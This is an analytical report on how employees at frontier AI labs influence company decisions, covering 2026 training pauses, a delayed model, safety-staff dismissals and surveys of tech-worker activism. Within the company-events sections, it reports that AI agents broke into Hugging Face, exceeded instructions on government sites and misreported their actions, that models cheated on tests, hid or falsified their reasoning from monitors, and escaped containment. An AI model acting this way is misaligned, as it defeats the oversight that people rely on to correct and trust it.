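Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that month. He said two things had convinced him that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and staff pressure was not one of them. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

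He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

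Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

Coxon's resignation is very probably why so many politicians spoke about AI in the same week. It explains the companies' actions much less well. OpenAI had paused training three weeks before he resigned, Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and OpenAI is unlikely to have settled its position on national regulation overnight. Coxon may have affected when the companies made their statements and how forcefully.

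### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported. It was the second such pause in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

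The following Monday OpenAI announced that it was delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributed the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), which described the release as cancelled, reported that tests had found the model could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar".

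This case is good evidence that researchers influenced OpenAI's decision. They raised their concerns before the company decided, it did what those concerns called for, and it linked the decision to them in its announcement. The researchers' test results also gave managers a concrete reason to wait.

OpenAI had other good reasons to look cautious. It had just admitted to the incidents on government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Releasing a model that its own testers distrusted could also have added to its legal risk, because it already faced lawsuits over deaths that families blamed on ChatGPT.

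Without the researchers' tests, managers would not have known about the model's faults and probably would not have delayed its release. But finding faults was the researchers' job, and no public evidence shows that executives wanted to release the model over their objections. The researchers were more like the Google privacy staff who reportedly obstructed Dragonfly by using their ordinary authority than the employees who signed petitions against it.

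### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Later that week, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 1 October. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes in detail what each side said afterwards.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust its work required.

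On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to The Information, which had published an article about the model on 1 September. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and protect open disagreement. They feared that managers would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access.

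Each of them described the dismissals differently.

| Researcher | Account of the dismissal |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it |
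| Balesni | He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests |

OpenAI responded on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify the violations.

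Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three, that OpenAI itself had brought in METR, or that Korbak's job included working with METR. People disagree about whether the three broke the company's rules and whether that was the real reason for their dismissal. A company may enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have embarrassed it, so the two explanations can overlap, as they could when Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell after Gebru.

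OpenAI's managers had reasons to resent outside scrutiny. In his letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal cited warnings about Astra from safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on for its Hugging Face investigation. But a company that has just suffered a leak will also examine closely how staff handle documents, whether or not it welcomes criticism. Wang's case fits the idea of a single campaign against METR less well than Korbak's does, because OpenAI gave her an unrelated reason. It would help outsiders judge if OpenAI published the relevant rules and a redacted summary of the violations.

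The evidence that the dismissals frightened other employees is suggestive but thin. The three wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They knew people inside the company, but they were also defending themselves. Staff kept talking to journalists, as reports in November showed, but did so anonymously. This can't be fairly compared with July, when OpenAI employees including Gao put their names to public comments about the danger of racing, because they had their employer's support. A better measure would be the number of safety objections staff raised internally before and after October, which OpenAI has the records to count.

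### Fears about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debate and said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to control in tests. An Anthropic mathematician had recently used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than 150 years.

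The sources described two technical problems. The first is that companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward. The second is that researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models sometimes hid that reasoning or produced a misleading version.

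Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Some proposed keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling only more limited products based on them. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the companies would put profit first.

Two dozen people can provide strong evidence that a debate is happening, particularly when they describe the same problems, but their accounts do not show how common each view is in companies with thousands of employees. Some of them did not work at either company, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are satisfied.

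In response to the proposal for internal use, Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The summer's events support this, since unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model from customers reduces misuse by outsiders but does not help contain agents that escape during the company's own testing.

### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

By December the two companies had taken several public steps to slow or interrupt their work.

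| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some tests | They needed more monitoring after models broke out |
| August | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | Security and alignment concerns |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | It needed more safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard |
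| November | Anthropic delays training its next model | It wanted better security and alignment |

The first three decisions followed incidents so closely that staff pressure isn't needed to explain them, though researchers may have influenced how long the pauses lasted. Anthropic's delay is more interesting because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had postponed pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to have more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

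Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, which gave its leaders a financial reason to keep up the pace. But investors also had something to gain, because protecting the weights protects the company's most valuable asset.

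Staff had publicly called for more caution before Anthropic decided on the delay, which moved towards what they wanted. In September, Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting Amodei's own essay. No document cites staff pressure as a reason for the delay. Researchers such as Hubinger plausibly helped to form Amodei's view over several years, but the public evidence is not enough to separate their influence from his own beliefs. The delay fell short of the complete halt to training that some people had asked for.

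OpenAI told Mills in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell how fully the requirements addressed employees' concerns, or whether staff wrote them.

The origin of OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI is clearer. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published a plan for industry-wide limits, which Altman called the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they proposed that companies agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. They wrote that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly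 aligned system if it was vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Pachocki suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is simple to calculate, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore miss some of the abilities that worried staff.

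Pachocki signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and four months later OpenAI's chief executive was promoting Pachocki's plan. That is strong evidence of one researcher's influence, but Pachocki was also among the company's most senior executives. The rank-and-file employees who signed the same statement had no comparable way to turn their views into company policy.

OpenAI's proposal also depends on agreement between competitors, and Altman and Brockman did not announce a limit that OpenAI would observe on its own. Anthropic's delay set the company back immediately but is due to end in January.

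## What surveys, interviews and employment data show

The disputes described so far became known because someone leaked, sued, resigned or signed a letter, so they can't show how often employees object to their employers' plans or how often managers give way. Researchers have looked for broader evidence in archives of protests, surveys, interviews and records of who changes jobs. Most of this work covers technology workers in general. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) points out that scholars of collective action have paid little attention to staff at AI laboratories, probably because they assumed that skilled, mobile people had little reason to resist.

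### Counting public protests

Researchers most often use the archive *Collective Action In Tech*, compiled by Tan and Nedzhvetskaya (2020). They searched news reports for terms such as "petition" or "strike" close to terms such as "employee", and added cases from organisers, journalists and the public. The archive includes only actions in which at least two workers acted together over something that mattered outside the company. The March 2023 version contains 506 actions, but it predates the OpenAI staff revolt and later disputes.

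Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, examined the 25 actions from 2010 to 2020 that involved AI. Ten were protests against specific contracts. Seven of the 25 involved Google, and none involved OpenAI or DeepMind. They also sorted the protesters' arguments into three kinds. Some workers said that an AI system harmed them personally, as Uber drivers did when they sued over an algorithm that fired people. Others claimed a say in how a customer used their work, which was the argument against Maven. A third group argued that they knew the system's faults better than their managers did. This argument is probably the hardest for a company to reject, because managers need the same knowledge to run the product.

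Nedzhvetskaya and Tan did not systematically record outcomes, so their list cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Inferring outcomes from the entries can be misleading. In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored the request but, according to the entry, banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month. Microsoft was following IBM and Amazon, so the ban may not have been a response to the employees. The entries also vary greatly in how much they cover. One covers more than 45 strikes by Chinese food-delivery drivers, while two concern Gebru's dismissal from Google.

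Two other studies counted protests differently.

| What the researchers counted | Number of actions | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related collective actions, 2010 to 2020 | 25 | Open letters (19) |
| Collective actions over ethics, up to 2021 | 150 | Letters and petitions (73) |
| Individual and collective actions at Google and Microsoft, late 1980s to March 2025 | 153 | Anonymous leaks (33) and internal protests such as petitions (33) |

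The second row comes from *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022), which found only 11 protest strikes, so technology workers mostly used the form of protest that demanded least of them. The paper also describes three campaigns in detail, but they were chosen because they had succeeded. In one, 2,843 technology workers pledged in December 2016 not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States. Twitter had been the only large technology company to refuse publicly, and Facebook, Google, Microsoft and others then made similar commitments. This was an easy promise because those companies had no registry contract to give up. The paper quotes the labour organiser Jane McAlevey's rule that "high concession costs require high power", which fits the difference between Google's small Maven contract and Microsoft's much larger headset deal.

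Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, narrowed 11,859 American newspaper articles to 154 relevant ones. The largest group of actions, 43, concerned pay, benefits and employment status. Only 22 were pro-Palestinian or anti-war protests. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, though this may partly reflect editors losing interest in a familiar story. Abdalla argues that successes have also become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from staff. The later military disputes are consistent with this, but the newspaper count does not establish it because it covers actions, not results.

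About 40% of the actions overlapped between Abdalla's list and *Collective Action In Tech*. If two lists are compiled independently, the share of one that also appears on the other is a rough estimate of how much of the total the other covers. By that reasoning, an archive of this kind could miss more than half of all public protests. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Famous protests are likely to appear on both lists, which makes the archives look more complete than they are. But Abdalla also included people acting alone, whom *Collective Action In Tech* excludes by design, and this reduces the overlap and makes the archives look less complete.

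These studies are also less independent than they appear. Collective Action in Tech, which maintains the archive, says four academic publications have used it as a primary source. Two of these are the studies by Boag and colleagues and by Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, so any kind of protest missing from the archive would be missing from both.

### What happens to people who organise

Protests over social causes seem to make later disputes over pay and conditions more likely. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025) used regression analysis and found that after technology workers took part in social activism, labour activism became more likely at the same company six months to a year later. The paper's explanation is that professionals first organise because they want their work to benefit society, and that campaigning builds solidarity among them but also brings them into conflict with management,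 after which some turn to unions and other labour activism.

The Alphabet Workers Union, which formed after the Google protests, and DeepMind's union campaign both fit this sequence. The regression does not establish that the first kind of protest causes the second, because unpopular management could provoke both. It also predicts only what workers do next, not whether the company changes its decisions. A failed protest may still have a delayed effect if workers learn from it how to organise.

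Personal risks may deter workers from organising. *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022) drew on interviews with 29 technology workers involved in collective action. Retaliation by employers, conflict with other workers and burnout were among the most common risks they had experienced. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 44 American worker-organisers, identified fragmented and unstable employment as another obstacle. Both studies are based on interviews with people who had organised, so they cannot show how many others were too worried to start.

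Abdalla asked current and former Google and Microsoft activists to compare 37 possible actions, and five of them completed a full set of comparisons. They generally thought that riskier actions had more impact. Resignation was an exception, ranking as the second riskiest group of actions but in the lower half for impact. They considered quitting in protest much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. They also saw high impact and relatively low risk in building a competing product, which is how Anthropic's founders responded to OpenAI. These ratings come from a very small group and reflect what activists expect, not what companies did.

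### Objections that never reach the press

The best evidence on private objections comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 115 people who had worked on software and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents had an average of 17 years' coding experience, and only 35 worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. The most common concerns were military use (raised by 17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). People volunteered for the survey because they had ethical concerns, so these numbers do not show how common such concerns are among software engineers.

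The interviews are more informative because they include successes and failures that no newspaper reported. Engineers succeeded most easily when they pointed out a mistake. After one noticed an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, the company investigated and found that someone had entered the wrong data. Objections to a deliberate feature met more resistance. On another project, the same engineer warned that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny some homeowners flood insurance, and suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit.

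People who objected to a company's whole business had the least hope of changing it. An engineer at a payday lender said there was no point in raising his concern, because he would in effect be asking the founders to close the company. OpenAI's and Google's critics differed in a similar way. OpenAI's asked for extra clauses in a Pentagon contract, while Google's wanted no classified work at all.

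The test of influence would have missed one success in the study. A machine-learning researcher worried that a project to identify people from photographs could be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for the original plan and persuaded them to build a system that only checked whether two photographs showed the same person. Any record of that decision would give staffing as the reason, although the researcher's motive was ethical. Other interviewees also presented ethical objections as problems of cost or marketing because managers were more willing to listen to those. Searching company documents for the words "staff pressure" would therefore miss some staff influence.

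Resigning or refusing work had mixed results. One contractor turned down work that troubled him, but the company hired someone else, and he wondered whether he should have taken the job and done it badly. Another interviewee thought his departure had probably ended a project, because nobody else on the team could deploy the models. A third heard that the client had cancelled after he quit. How easily the company could replace the objector seems to have mattered more than how strongly he objected, as Belfield's account of bargaining power would predict.

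Savings and immigration status affected who could risk losing their job. Some respondents could resign because they had money or family support. Others had dependants, or held American work visas and would have to leave the country if they didn't quickly find another job. Visas probably matter at AI laboratories too, since they recruit internationally. Petitions may therefore understate opposition among employees on visas.

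Surveys suggest that many developers have doubts but fewer feel able to act on them. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) asked software practitioners about ethical problems in their own products. Of the 123 who reported such a problem, 61% felt that their opinions on it were valued, but a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a separate survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and most said they would knowingly ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. They had little reason to make themselves look worse than they are, although people often misjudge what they would do in an imagined situation.

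### Ethics staff and product managers

Some companies employ people to raise ethical problems. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed such staff and found that they spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. The staff tried to get involved early in a product's development and presented their proposals as improvements in quality. They therefore often had to persuade someone else to act.

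In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists, and found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when it relied on numbers and automated tools. This may help explain why OpenAI's safety testers, who could show that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to meet a standard, had more visible success than colleagues who objected to advertising or military work on principle.

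Engineers and ethics staff tended to see product managers as gatekeepers who could stop a harmful feature. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves about generative AI. They interviewed 25, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs through a paid online panel. The product managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who applied standards set by their superiors. One assumed that other teams had already checked whether a tool was responsible to use. If engineers defer to product managers, and product managers defer to executives or another department, they can pass a concern along without anyone deciding what to do about it.

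In the survey, 77% said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" meant was a challenge for them or their team. About 80% had taken at least one step to use AI responsibly, but the most common steps took fairly little effort.

| Step taken | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 47% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asking about a model's data and limitations | 38% |
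| Testing for bias | 30% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25% |
| Attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses | 14% |

Respondents were much more likely to report the expensive steps if their company had a policy on generative AI or leaders who were committed to using it responsibly. Smith and colleagues write that some practices became "up to fourteen times more likely", but this figure is an odds ratio of 14.4, and readers who treat it as a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the difference. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people at companies without a policy test their systems by attacking them, their odds are 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a probability of about 43%, which is about nine times as high.

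The survey also cannot show that policies cause testing, since a company that cares about safety may introduce both. Google funded the research, and a large technology company helped to recruit the interviewees. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and a fifth worked in information technology. Still, the results give employees good reason to press for formal policies, because a product manager who agrees with them may lack the authority or budget to do much alone.

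### What machine-learning researchers want

Opinion surveys can show which demands are likely to unite staff. In 2019 Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, publishing the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers had a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook or national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics.

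A strong majority also thought that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. This is consistent with the later complaints at DeepMind and OpenAI, because researchers who support withholding dangerous methods can still object when a company withholds embarrassing results.

The survey took place before ChatGPT made the field so profitable, and most of the people invited did not reply. But it helps explain why the 2026 letters focused on autonomous weapons and surveillance, since a petition against all military work would have divided the people it needed to persuade.

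### Who moves where

Employment records cover people who never sign a letter or speak to a journalist. The *State of Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, used public career information and found that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Zeki Data's later hiring figures show a similar pattern.

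Career profiles list employers and dates but not reasons, so they cannot show whether people joined Anthropic because they considered it the safest company. People may also have moved because Anthropic was growing quickly and its shares were becoming much more valuable. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, so a database would count him as a gain for Anthropic, but he soon resigned in protest at both companies. Zeki's data on DeepMind also weaken the safety explanation, because almost as many of the people who left went to Meta as to Anthropic, and few would choose Meta for its caution.

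Researchers could learn more by comparing departure rates between groups of staff. If safety concerns were driving people away from OpenAI, its safety staff should have left at a higher rate than engineers with similar pay and experience, and the gap should have widened after the company closed the Superalignment team in May 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate of the departures is suggestive but has no comparison group. Interviews with departing staff would also help if someone other than the employer conducted them.

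Even if people move for safety reasons, their old employer may not respond by becoming safer. Managers first have to believe this is why they are losing people. They can then either change the practice that made people leave or keep it and offer the remaining staff more money, which may be cheaper than delaying a product. Amodei has described rivals taking an interest in practices that recruits praised. His account is plausible for small changes, but it can't be tested with SignalFire's or Zeki's figures.

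Departures could also make a company less cautious. In a hypothetical laboratory of 100 researchers, 30 often object to management's decisions. If 30% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave each year, objectors will make up 25% of the remaining staff after one year and about 21% after two. Management would then face less opposition, even though nobody had changed their mind or become afraid to speak. Hirschman predicted something similar when he described the most demanding parents leaving a declining school.

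New recruits can reverse this, and a departure may also provoke the people who stay, as Gebru's did at Google. Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024, but some of its employees still signed the letter on military AI in 2026. Without regular surveys of the same staff, outsiders can't tell whether objections at OpenAI have become rarer or are just raised in different ways.

### The missing study

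None of these studies follows a representative group of objections, including private and failed ones as well as public ones, from the first complaint to the final decision. Protest archives leave out private objections, interviewees choose to take part, and employment records show departures but not the arguments that came before them.

This gap could greatly change estimates of staff influence. Suppose that employees at several companies held 20 public protests in a year and won five of them, a success rate of 25%. Suppose they also raised 200 objections privately, which newspapers did not report. If managers accepted 80 of those objections, staff would have won 39% of all their disputes. If managers accepted only ten, the overall rate would be 7%.

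A good study would take a random sample of technical staff at several frontier developers and ask them every few months about any objections they had raised. It would record what each person wanted before the company decided, whom they told, how much the change would cost, and what had happened a year later. Researchers would also need to ask managers which plans they had dropped because they expected staff to object. Answers would have to be anonymous, particularly for people on visas or with large amounts of unvested equity.

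Companies already collect some information about employees' views and objections. Boag and colleagues cite an internal Facebook survey in which the share of employees with confidence in the company's leaders fell from 75% to 47% within weeks in 2020, after Facebook left up a post by President Trump that many staff thought incited violence. Frontier developers also have records of launch reviews, safety complaints and exit interviews. With access to those records, independent researchers could compare the objections managers accepted with the ones they rejected.
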